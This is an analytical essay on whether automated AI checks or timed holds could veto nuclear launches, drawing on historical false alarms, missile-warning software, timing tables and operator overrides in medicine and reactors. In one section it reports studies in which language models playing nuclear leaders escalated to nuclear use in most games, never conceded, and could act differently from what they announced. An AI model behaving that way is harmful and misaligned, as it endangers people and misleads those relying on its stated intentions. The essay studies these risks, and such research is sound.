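The 1979 training tape is a harder case. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that it would have fooled an AI, which is right if the AI takes its data from the computer running the tape. However, officers identified the false alarm within minutes by contacting the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles. A machine with its own connection to those sites, or at least a record of where each reading came from, could have done the same.

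The radar at Thule had only just entered service when its computers reported an attack, reputedly with 99.9% certainty, after detecting echoes from the Moon. A radar works out distance by timing an echo. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to one of the later pulses will place the object far too close. Officers at NORAD doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The radar data did not identify the object as the Moon, but any almanac would have given the Moon's position. A fixed rule could have caught the error by checking whether the Moon was in view, but only if its designers had thought to include that check. A model trained on the radar's earlier returns would have had very few to learn from.

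In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had little more evidence than a machine would have had. According to Chatham House, he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. The data included the number of missiles, but his conclusion from it depended on what an attacker was likely to do. A designer could turn his reasoning into a rule that holds back any warning of fewer than, say, 20 missiles. That rule would also hold back a true warning of a small strike meant to kill the country's leaders.

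Ground radars could have distinguished a false alarm from a real attack, but only after any missiles rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch. Until then, the radars would have detected nothing in either case.

Russian procedure lets an operator raise doubts like Petrov's. According to Hruby and Miller, an automatic warning goes to the leadership, while an operator on duty reports it through a separate channel and can argue for blocking it if they suspect an error. An AI that flagged suspicious warnings could use the same channel without the power to stop them.

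In 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but the rocket's early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crew never received the notice. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, though specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was. After a few minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. A machine with only the radar data would have had to wait for that track, but one that also had the notice could have matched the rocket to the planned launch much sooner.

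With the right connections, a fairly simple machine might have caught four of the five. That estimate is generous, because we know in hindsight which connections it needed. Its designers would have had to supply the almanac and the launch notices before anyone knew they would matter. People also caught all five alarms in time, so we cannot learn from these cases how a machine would do on the alarms that people miss, which are the ones that would justify a veto. And because none of the five was an attack, a machine that called every warning false would have got them all right.

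### Too few examples to learn from

Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents every month, according to Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024). These include launches and false tracks, so engineers can train a model to distinguish a rocket from something that merely looks like one. But warning centres have almost no data for training a model to distinguish a nuclear attack from a convincing false alarm.

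Even if the five historical alarms were a fair sample, getting all of them right would prove little, because a check that misses 45% of false alarms still has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 1%, testers would need it to catch about 300 independent false alarms without a miss. They would need a similar number of true attacks to show that it wrongly vetoes fewer than 1% of those, but they have no true attacks to test it on.

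Simulation can partly make up for the lack of real data. Hruby and Miller explain that designers can model the physics of rocket combustion to predict how a little-tested missile will look to a sensor. But they consider simulated data no substitute for large amounts of real data, and little exists so far for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at very high speed. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Civilian machine learning has advanced partly because researchers share large data sets and find each other's mistakes, which they can't do with classified warning data.

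A simulation also contains only what its designers thought to include. A simulation built in 1960 would probably have left out the Moon. In a situation that its rules or training did not cover, an AI can go badly wrong instead of becoming gradually less accurate. Hruby and Miller call this "brittle failure".

A crisis is likely to produce situations unlike those in a model's training data. Chatham House sees the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, aircraft disperse, submarines leave port, and each side may jam the other's radars. All of this would look abnormal compared with data from quiet years, although none of it means that missiles are in the air. A model trained on other kinds of crisis might misclassify it too.

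Radio astronomers can test a detector by adding thousands of artificial signals to real recordings, which designers of warning systems can't do. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) reports such a test on a neural network that searches radio-telescope data for signs of alien technology. The network was trained once and did not change afterwards. In 15,000 trials, it missed signals with unfamiliar shapes, and it got worse at finding even familiar signals as they grew brighter. It also flagged one family of interference about as readily as it detected real signals. When the researchers added a filter to remove these false alarms, it removed the true detections as well.

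The false alarms occurred because the network analysed only recordings made while the telescope pointed at its target, not the comparison recordings made while it pointed elsewhere. It could therefore judge what a signal looked like but not where it came from. An AI with the same weakness could not have recognised the 1979 training tape. The error rates don't carry over to missile warning, which uses different sensors and models, but the brightness problem is a useful caution. Few designers would expect a detector to do worse on a stronger signal, and nobody would have found this problem without thousands of trials.

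### Missile-warning software in 2026

Most public work on machine learning for missile warning deals with the narrower question of whether an object is a missile. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false tracks from the Space Force's infrared warning satellites. According to Defense News, the software compares an object's speed, shape and altitude with those of known missiles. If the object doesn't seem to be a real missile, the software flags it for an operator, who decides. John Stengel, a Northrop director, said he had "never heard of replacing the human in these scenarios".

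Stengel also explained that the need is growing because more sensitive sensors detect more real events but also produce more false tracks. Northrop hoped to deliver the software in early 2025, but no results seem to be public. Agahi (2026) still qualifies the software's benefits with "if successful" in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

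*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit that closed on 24 September 2026, asks companies for AI that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must display new data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. It must also give confidence scores and show its reasoning and the origin of its data. A reliable record of origin might have revealed that the 1979 false alarm came from a training tape.

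The Pentagon is less exact about accuracy than about speed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), companies should demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. That may be a sensible standard for a tool that helps analysts, but an automated veto would need separate limits on how many false alarms it may miss and how many true warnings it may stop, since a system can improve on one by getting worse at the other. The Pentagon's request does not propose a veto on nuclear use, but it allows alerts to feed automated workflows as well as human analysts, so engineers could later connect such software to an automatic stop.

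Confidence scores need testing. A score of 90% is accurate only if about nine in ten of the warnings that receive it are true. Engineers can check this for missile launches, which happen often, but not for nuclear attacks. The computers at Thule reported almost the highest possible confidence in a warning that was false.

Agahi also describes how AI could help verify a warning by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches, or by looking for unusual patterns that suggest a faulty sensor. Signature comparison might have helped in 1983, if sunlight on clouds differs enough from a rocket's exhaust. Fault detection could have helped in 1980, if it had covered the communication lines as well as the sensors. Neither would have explained the Norwegian rocket, which was a real launch detected by working equipment. As Agahi points out, a machine may be good at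 detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models might supply some of that context by reading, for example, Norway's launch notice or a news report that Khrushchev was in New York. No public study seems to have tested whether a model can use such facts to judge an attack warning. Researchers have instead asked what language models would do as leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis.

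Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

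At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

These results are weak evidence that a real AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side won by gaining enough of it. The models had no warning data to check and no power to stop anyone else's launch. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on all the findings and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.

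GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot entirely separate the two effects. The results still matter for a veto because a warning check would also have to work against a deadline, and testing it without one might be misleading.

The other result is that in two games Gemini forecast less escalation than occurred. On the last turn of one, it predicted an all-out conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it did. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. In the other game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, yet it forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which the accident rule also turned into all-out war.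 Payne counts both as failures of prediction, but the second was partly bad luck. The first is more worrying for a warning check, because a model that has seen only false alarms might likewise treat that record as evidence that the next warning is false.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently eight models respond to 151 expert-written scenarios. Variations in country and wording turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

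A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in at least four runs on 67%. The researchers shuffled the options on each run and used a setting that lets answers vary, so some disagreement was to be expected. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Even so, a check that might reverse its answer when run again would be hard to trust with the power to block nuclear use.

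The models' answers also depended on how the researchers described the scenario. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was the country deciding. Three chose them more often when extra sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues point out that differences between countries may be strategically appropriate. In a warning check, though, a model could judge the same radar track differently depending on which country it identifies as having fired the missile.

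### What several checks can add

If a single check is unreliable, a designer might use several and combine their results by vote. The benefit depends on how each check errs and whether they err together. Suppose a hypothetical check correctly vetoes 90% of false alarms and wrongly vetoes 5% of true warnings.

How often an automated system's vetoes would be wrong depends on how many of the warnings are real. Suppose the system stops 90% of false warnings and 5% of real ones. If only one warning in 1,000 is real, it stops about 899 of the 999 false ones and has a 5% chance of stopping the real one, so almost all of its vetoes are right. If war is so close that 900 of every 1,000 warnings are real, it stops 90 of the 100 false ones and 45 of the 900 real ones. One veto in three is then wrong, even though the system's error rates haven't changed. A good peacetime record would therefore be weak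 evidence of how far to trust its vetoes in a crisis.

Adding two more checks of the same quality would raise the share of false alarms caught from 90% to 99.9% (1 − 0.1³), if the checks' errors are independent and any one of them can veto. It would also raise the share of true warnings wrongly vetoed from 5% to 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). Letting any one check veto has the same drawback for launch orders.

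Requiring two of the three checks to object gives a better balance. They catch a false alarm if all three object (0.9³) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), for a total of 97.2%. The same calculation with 5% in place of 90% gives a wrongful veto rate of about 0.7%. Both figures are better than the 90% and 5% for a single check.

This improvement depends on the checks' errors being independent. A common-cause error is a single fault or gap that makes several checks fail together. Suppose each check still catches 90% of false alarms and wrongly vetoes 5% of true warnings, but half of its errors are common-cause and the rest are independent. The common-cause errors then make all three checks miss 5% of false alarms and wrongly veto 2.5% of true warnings.

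| Rule | Errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | Catches 90%, wrongly vetoes 5% | The same | The same |
| Any one of three can veto | 99.9% and 14.3% | 95.0% and 9.8% | 90% and 5% |
| Two of three must object | 97.2% and 0.7% | 94.2% and 2.7% | 90% and 5% |

If the checks share half their errors, the any-one rule misses one false alarm in 20, compared with one in 1,000 when errors are independent, and the two-of-three rule produces nearly four times as many wrongful vetoes. If they share all their errors, three checks are no better than one.

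Adding more checks would not solve this. With half the errors shared, a hundred checks under the any-one rule would still miss 5% of false alarms, and they would wrongly veto about 93% of true warnings. A designer who tested each check separately would not see the problem, because each would still catch 90% of false alarms and wrongly veto only 5% of true warnings. To find it, the designer would have to test the checks together on the same cases, and suitable cases are scarce.

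The historical alarms suggest how several checks can make the same error. In 1979, any algorithm examining the data from the NORAD computer would have classified the tape as an attack. In 1983, several programs reading the same satellite data would all have had to interpret the same patch of sunlight. Checks built by different companies can also share a blind spot if they learn from the same simulations. Running one language model several times and taking the majority answer removes some random variation but leaves any consistent bias. An enemy trying to deceive the system would look for errors the checks share.

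Dual phenomenology, the pairing of satellites with ground radars, avoids many errors that would affect both sensors, but new weapons may weaken it. Ground radars detect hypersonic missiles late in flight, so Hruby and Miller think a future system might rely on two kinds of space-based sensor instead. The two would still detect missiles in different ways, but both would observe from orbit and might depend on the same data links.

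A check can also be independent because it uses a different kind of information, such as the 1995 launch notice. That notice would have helped identify a planned research flight but could not have shown that an unannounced launch was an attack. Ground radar remains the stronger check on a satellite warning, but officers would have to wait for missiles to come into its view.

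## What a delay costs when warning time is short

Waiting for radar, or for an automated system's assessment, uses minutes that a president may need to decide. How many minutes the president can spare depends mainly on how long the missiles take to arrive.

### Three warning times

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute account of the American response to a Russian missile attack. The table compares this with two shorter flights. The first is a missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine near the American coast, which would take about ten minutes to arrive according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation. The table assumes that each of Blair's steps takes as long in this case as in his account. The second is a missile fired between India and Pakistan, for which *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates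 a shortest flight time of 300 seconds. All times in the table are minutes after launch.

| Step | Intercontinental missile from Russia | Submarine missile fired close in | Pakistan to New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | Radar has the missile's course by about 2 |
| First assessment | By 4 | By 4 | No known figure |
| Leader alerted, advisers called, options briefed | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 | No known figure |
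| Decision | 10 to 17 | No time left | No known figure |
| Leader proves his identity and the order goes out | 17 to 20 | No time left | No known figure |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 20 to 22 | No time left | No known figure |
| Silo missiles launch | 22 to 27 | No time left | No known figure |
| First warheads arrive | 27 to 30 | About 10 | About 5 |

One estimate gives the president seven minutes to decide in the intercontinental case. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, after officers have worked out whether the attack is real. Estimates of how long the launch then takes agree more closely. A 1975 RAND report, described in the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), estimated that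 Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided. In Blair's timeline they leave their silos five to ten minutes after the decision. Either way there is very little slack, since the last missile leaves at minute 27 and the first warheads may arrive in the same minute.

If a submarine attacked from close to the coast, the president would have to decide by minute 5 to launch even one missile by minute 10. Minute 5 is one minute after the first assessment and before anyone has briefed him. Silos far inland would have slightly longer to launch, but the president might be dead by then.

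India and Pakistan have even less time. According to Scientific American, an Indian radar could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, leaving 190 seconds of a five-minute flight. Americans once needed eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. Even if a missile took about seven minutes to fly from Pakistan to New Delhi, NTI thinks a warning would be extremely unlikely to reach the prime minister before the missile hit. In *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) proposed that both countries agree not to install early-warning systems, because the systems would be of no real use and would make an inadvertent war more likely.

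### Holds of 30 seconds, three minutes and ten minutes

Suppose a machine holds the launch order just before it goes out, and nobody hurries to make up the time.

| Hold | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile fired close in | Pakistan to New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The last silo missile leaves at 27½, so nearly all could still launch in time | The president must decide by 4½ | Uses about a sixth of the 190 seconds |
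| 3 minutes | The last leaves at 30; up to three-fifths could still be in their silos when warheads start to arrive | He must decide by 2, before the first assessment | Leaves ten seconds |
| 10 minutes | Launches run from 32 to 37, so launch on warning is lost | Lasts as long as the flight | Lasts twice as long as the flight |

The president could offset the hold by giving up some of his own time. A three-minute hold would leave him four of his seven minutes, or none by Lewis's estimate. A ten-minute hold is too long to offset this way, because even if he gave up all seven minutes, the last missile would not launch until minute 30.

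A hold undermines launch on warning most in an attack with intercontinental missiles, which leaves just enough time to launch before impact. A hold matters less for India and Pakistan, or for the United States when a submarine fires from near its coast, because the flight is so short that launching before impact is barely possible even without a hold.

In the shorter cases, the main danger of a delay is that the leader will be killed before he can give any order. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. They point out that extra minutes of warning would give a president a better chance to evacuate. A machine that held back the warning would take those minutes away, so a hold should stop only the launch,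 not the evacuation.

Some holds add almost no delay because they run alongside other steps. In Blair's timeline, ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is still deciding. A rule that no order may go out before radar confirms the attack would cause no delay if he took his full seven minutes, but it could delay the order by five minutes if he decided at minute 10.

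Submarines also leave time for a delay. According to NTI, the launch process takes two minutes for a silo missile and twelve for a submarine missile, so a ten-minute hold on board could run while the crew prepared to fire. The hold would help only if somebody could cancel the order during those ten minutes, and Lewis says that nobody can currently countermand an order once the president has sent it.

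Even a short hold might catch a simple mistake. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Thirty seconds might be enough for a machine to compare such a message with the Pentagon's original.

### Whether faster software could pay for the hold

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say that it gives the leader more time. In a system with a veto, this is true only if the software speeds up the warning, the veto uses only part of the time saved, and the leader gets the rest.

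In the *PONI Live Debate* (2025) at CSIS, a Washington research institute, the space and defence consultant Sarah Mineiro argued that faster machine processing would give people longer to think. An intercontinental missile's flight time is more or less fixed at 25 to 30 minutes, she said, so people have more of that time left if machines process the data and work out the flight paths faster. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, mostly attacked the reliability of AI. If he is right, the president might gain a few minutes but have false information to work from.

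Even instant processing could save at most four minutes, the time that detection and first assessment take in Blair's timeline. Chambers and colleagues conclude that perfect detection of a large attack would gain "only additional seconds or minutes". A three-minute hold would use up most of the four minutes, and a ten-minute hold would far exceed them.

Better connections and more practice might save as much time as better software. Blair allows five minutes for alerting the president and getting his advisers on the line, and notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in real events as well as exercises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, similarly says that nobody has tested the promised gain in time against other ways of getting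 it, such as a change in doctrine.

The leader may not get whatever time is left. Some workshop participants feared that AI analysis, which was supposed to give leaders more time, would leave them less by encouraging quicker decisions. If the assessment arrived at minute 2 instead of minute 4, for example, officers might come to expect an answer by minute 15 instead of 17. *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (2021), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Indian and Pakistani experts named AI and hypersonic weapons among the technologies that might shorten reaction times further.

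The natural reply is that faster software doesn't make a missile arrive any sooner, so the president can usefully decide as late as before and can ignore anyone who wants an earlier answer. Chambers and colleagues want conference procedures that put no pressure on him to decide. This reply seems good for an intercontinental attack, but it is weaker for a regional war that lasts for days, where no missile's flight sets the deadline and the pace depends on what commanders are used to and how fast the enemy moves. So far neither the fear nor the reply has much evidence behind it.

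A hold protects some time from this pressure because officers cannot speed up the timer. But the president benefits only if he keeps receiving information and can still change his mind while the timer runs.

### Weapons that can wait

A pause does little harm if the weapons will survive it. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A ten-minute hold would move that to between minutes 45 and 50. Bombers based in the United States need eight to twelve hours, so the same hold would make little difference to them.

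Silo missiles are different because they can't be moved out of the way. Even so, Chambers and colleagues think a president would feel strong pressure to launch them only during a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. If the enemy aimed at a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, but a country that keeps its whole arsenal in a few silos could lose all of it in the same ten minutes.

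Both the weapons and the ability to send the launch order have to survive. If a ten-minute hold delays transmission until minutes 28 to 30, the order goes out just as warheads begin to land, possibly on the command centre that is sending it.

Analysts disagree about how much these minutes matter. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer requires quick launch of land-based missiles, since most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option because it makes an enemy less sure that a first strike would work. They also reject de-alerting, or altering weapons so that they take hours or days to launch. In a crisis, they argue, each side would race to restore its forces, and an enemy would be tempted to strike before the other side had finished. A permanent ten-minute hold would not cause such a race, because there would be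 nothing to restore, but it would leave the silos exposed for ten minutes longer.

### When no attack is on its way

A president considering the first use of nuclear weapons usually doesn't have to act before incoming warheads arrive. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes an argument that, in less extreme circumstances, the president could take the time to consult Congress before a launch. If there is time to consult Congress, there is time for a ten-minute hold, and a hold of several hours might be acceptable.

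Pre-emption is the exception. Chambers and colleagues imagine the United States receiving intelligence that North Korea is about to send its mobile launchers out of their bases, or is preparing to fire. The United States might then have only minutes to destroy the launchers, and a ten-minute hold could let them escape. But Chambers and colleagues also warn that intelligence about an enemy's intentions may be far more ambiguous than warning of an imminent launch. A mistaken strike is therefore a serious danger, which is a reason to want the hold even in this case.

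Retaliation isn't always urgent either. If an enemy used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, Chambers and colleagues think the United States might feel pressure to answer within hours or a few days, but with no definite deadline. The harm from a hold depends on whether something will be lost while the president waits, which is only loosely related to who fires first.

A flexible rule could set a long hold when sensors report nothing and a short one, or none, when they report an attack. But a false alarm would then shorten or remove the hold just when it was needed, so the designer would still need a separate check on the warning before shortening the hold.

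### When the hold runs out

If the president says nothing more, a hold must end by default in either launch or cancellation. With a three-minute hold, the choice of default may not matter much, because the hold would end between minutes 21 and 23, before any intercontinental warhead arrived, and the president would probably still be in contact. A ten-minute hold would end as the warheads were landing, and the default might then decide whether the country responded.

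Launching by default when the hold expires has one clear advantage. The president's silence is some evidence that the attack is real, because in a false alarm no warheads arrive and he should be alive and able to cancel. Suppose, using invented figures, that he is out of contact at the end of the hold in 40% of real attacks and 2% of false alarms. Cancelling by default would then block 40% of the responses to real attacks, while launching by default would let through 2% of the launches ordered on false alarms. If a launch on a false alarm does 20 times as much harm as a failure to respond, launching by default is the better rule only when the attack is more than 50% likely to be real.

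The calculation leaves out a president who is still in contact and believes the false alarm. Neither rule would stop him, because he would leave the order in place under one and renew it under the other. The calculation also assumes that communications rarely fail during a false alarm, which may be too optimistic in a crisis, when an enemy might be jamming them.

Perimeter, the Soviet back-up system, reportedly included a long wait of this kind. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it would wait between about 15 minutes and an hour after detecting a nuclear explosion, and an order could halt it during that time. Silence counted in favour of retaliation only after an explosion. An automated veto would impose its delay before any explosion, when silence is much weaker evidence of an attack.

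## How operators treat automatic stops

A hold on a nuclear launch is useful only if the people on duty let it run. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which nuclear crews faced an automated veto. The closest evidence comes from other people whose work a machine can interrupt, such as doctors, air traffic controllers, reactor operators and fighter pilots.

### A drug alert that blocked too much

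Taking the anti-clotting drug warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. In 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of a computer alert that blocked orders putting a patient on both drugs. They called it a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, a doctor could lift the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* (CPOE is the software doctors use to enter orders) describes the procedure as a call to the pharmacy.

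The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, which Penn Medicine describes as an intervention by a pharmacist and HCPLive as a pop-up warning that was easy to dismiss. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The block succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%) and the usual practice in 20 of 148 (13.5%).

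The university's review board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving some patients without it would be unethical. After six months the board ended the trial early, because four patients in the block group had waited too long for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

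Strom thought the doctors had probably been distracted while ordering and never called the pharmacist. If so, nobody had decided to refuse treatment, but because the block had no time limit, a forgotten call had the same effect as a refusal. A nuclear veto that an officer must lift could fail the same way if he were distracted, and he would have minutes to notice instead of days.

If the usual practice would have stopped 13.5% of the 194 orders, the block stopped about 85 more and caused four serious delays. A hospital might accept that ratio, especially if it could shorten the delays. But a government may give only one real nuclear order in its history, so it cannot count on dozens of good vetoes to outweigh a wrongful one.

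The trial also shows that an inconvenient block does not stop everyone. Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes in 83 of the 194 cases. Some were presumably right to do so, since Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year at its hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Warnings that doctors can dismiss

A hospital in Shanghai uses prescription-review software with three levels of alert, which resemble some of the grades of authority described earlier. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied the 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024.

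| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged prescriptions | Share never issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the type of problem may explain part of the difference. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions with a wrong dose or frequency but only 2% of those that gave a drug for the wrong condition. A doctor can correct a dose by changing a number, but deciding whether a drug suits a patient takes judgement, and doctors may trust their own judgement more than the software. A check on whether a nuclear order is wise would face the same resistance.

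The warning level also includes a short timed hold. If a doctor gives a reason and a pharmacist is online, the pharmacist has 30 seconds to object before the prescription goes through. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews, or about one in five. Doctors rejected 60 of the pharmacists' 220 objections. A nuclear hold that gave a second officer 30 seconds to object might also often expire without an answer, and in a crisis that officer would have more to do than a pharmacist has on an ordinary day.

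Clinicians override about 80% of warnings about drug combinations, according to an estimate in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review that had not yet been peer-reviewed. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), puts the figure at 90%.

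A high override rate can reflect either good judgment or carelessness. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are right and a doctor overrides 90. She makes no mistakes if she overrides only the wrong ones, but she misses about nine of the 10 right ones if she dismisses alerts without reading them. Real doctors seem to fall anywhere between these extremes, since the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the true ones.

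Even alerts that people mostly ignore can do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. An automated flag on a nuclear decision might likewise be worth having if it changed the decision one time in ten.

Stronger stops encourage people to find ways around them. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of hard stops, defined much as they are here. Three of the four studies that compared hard with soft stops found the hard ones more effective, but none compared how often the two harmed patients. *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, Bresnick's account of the same review, describes some of the workarounds. In one hospital, doctors avoided a form because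 it contained hard stops. In another, staff seemed to be entering false data to stay below the threshold for triggering one.

False data would be especially harmful in a warning system because other people rely on the same records. An officer who marked a sensor as "under maintenance" to prevent a veto would also mislead everyone else who used that sensor.

### When false alarms cost trust

False alerts do not always destroy trust. Air traffic controllers do not ignore most of their warnings, even though many are false. Their software alerts them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, or when one is flying too low. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded,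 so they may have counted some neglected true alerts as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months to be false.

False alerts don't always lead controllers to ignore true ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 real-world alerts, of which 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond late more often, and they did not let more aircraft come too close to each other. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

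*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a different result from an experiment with student pilots. The students performed a tracking task, which stood in for flying, while a cockpit display alerted them to nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, they complied with the alerts less and did better at the tracking task. They may have shifted their attention to the task that seemed more useful.

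The controllers' experience and radar screens may explain some of the difference. A controller can look at the two aircraft and decide whether the alert makes sense, so a false one takes only a glance to dismiss and does little to make him doubt the next. The student pilots had to attend to a second task at the same time.

By this reasoning, a false veto would damage a missile launch crew's trust in the machine more than a warning officer's. The officer can call the radar sites to check, but a launch crew underground has an order and a set of codes but no view of the attack, so it cannot tell whether the machine is right.

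### Reactor operators who overrode their protection

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut itself down within seconds of a fault, as its designers intended. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water back in. The operators sharply reduced this flow within a few more minutes.

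The operators did this because an instrument showed the water level rising in the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill. A panel light also seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The water fell below the top of the core, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running.

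Operators can override an automatic system that is working correctly while conscientiously following their training. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no indication from the pumps of why they had started, but the water-level reading gave them a plausible reason to turn the flow down. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977, but their reactor was at low power and its core survived. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

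At Chernobyl in April 1986, the operators disabled some of the reactor's protection before a test. They wanted to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps for a short time. They had disconnected the emergency cooling system. They also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped receiving steam, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. The test was about ten hours late because grid controllers had asked the plant to keep supplying power.

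Chernobyl is good evidence that people will switch off protection to finish a job, but weaker evidence that doing so caused the disaster. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier account, putting more blame on the reactor's design and accepting that the operating rules had allowed operators to switch off some of the protection. Because of a serious flaw, the control rods briefly strengthened the reaction in part of the core as they went in, so an earlier automatic shutdown might have set off the same surge of power.

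Operators should find reactor protection systems easier to accept than a veto on nuclear use, because a needless shutdown leaves the reactor safe. If trained reactor crews still override these systems, launch crews who believe that missiles are about to hit their country have a much stronger reason to override a veto.

### Why pilots accept a machine that takes the controls

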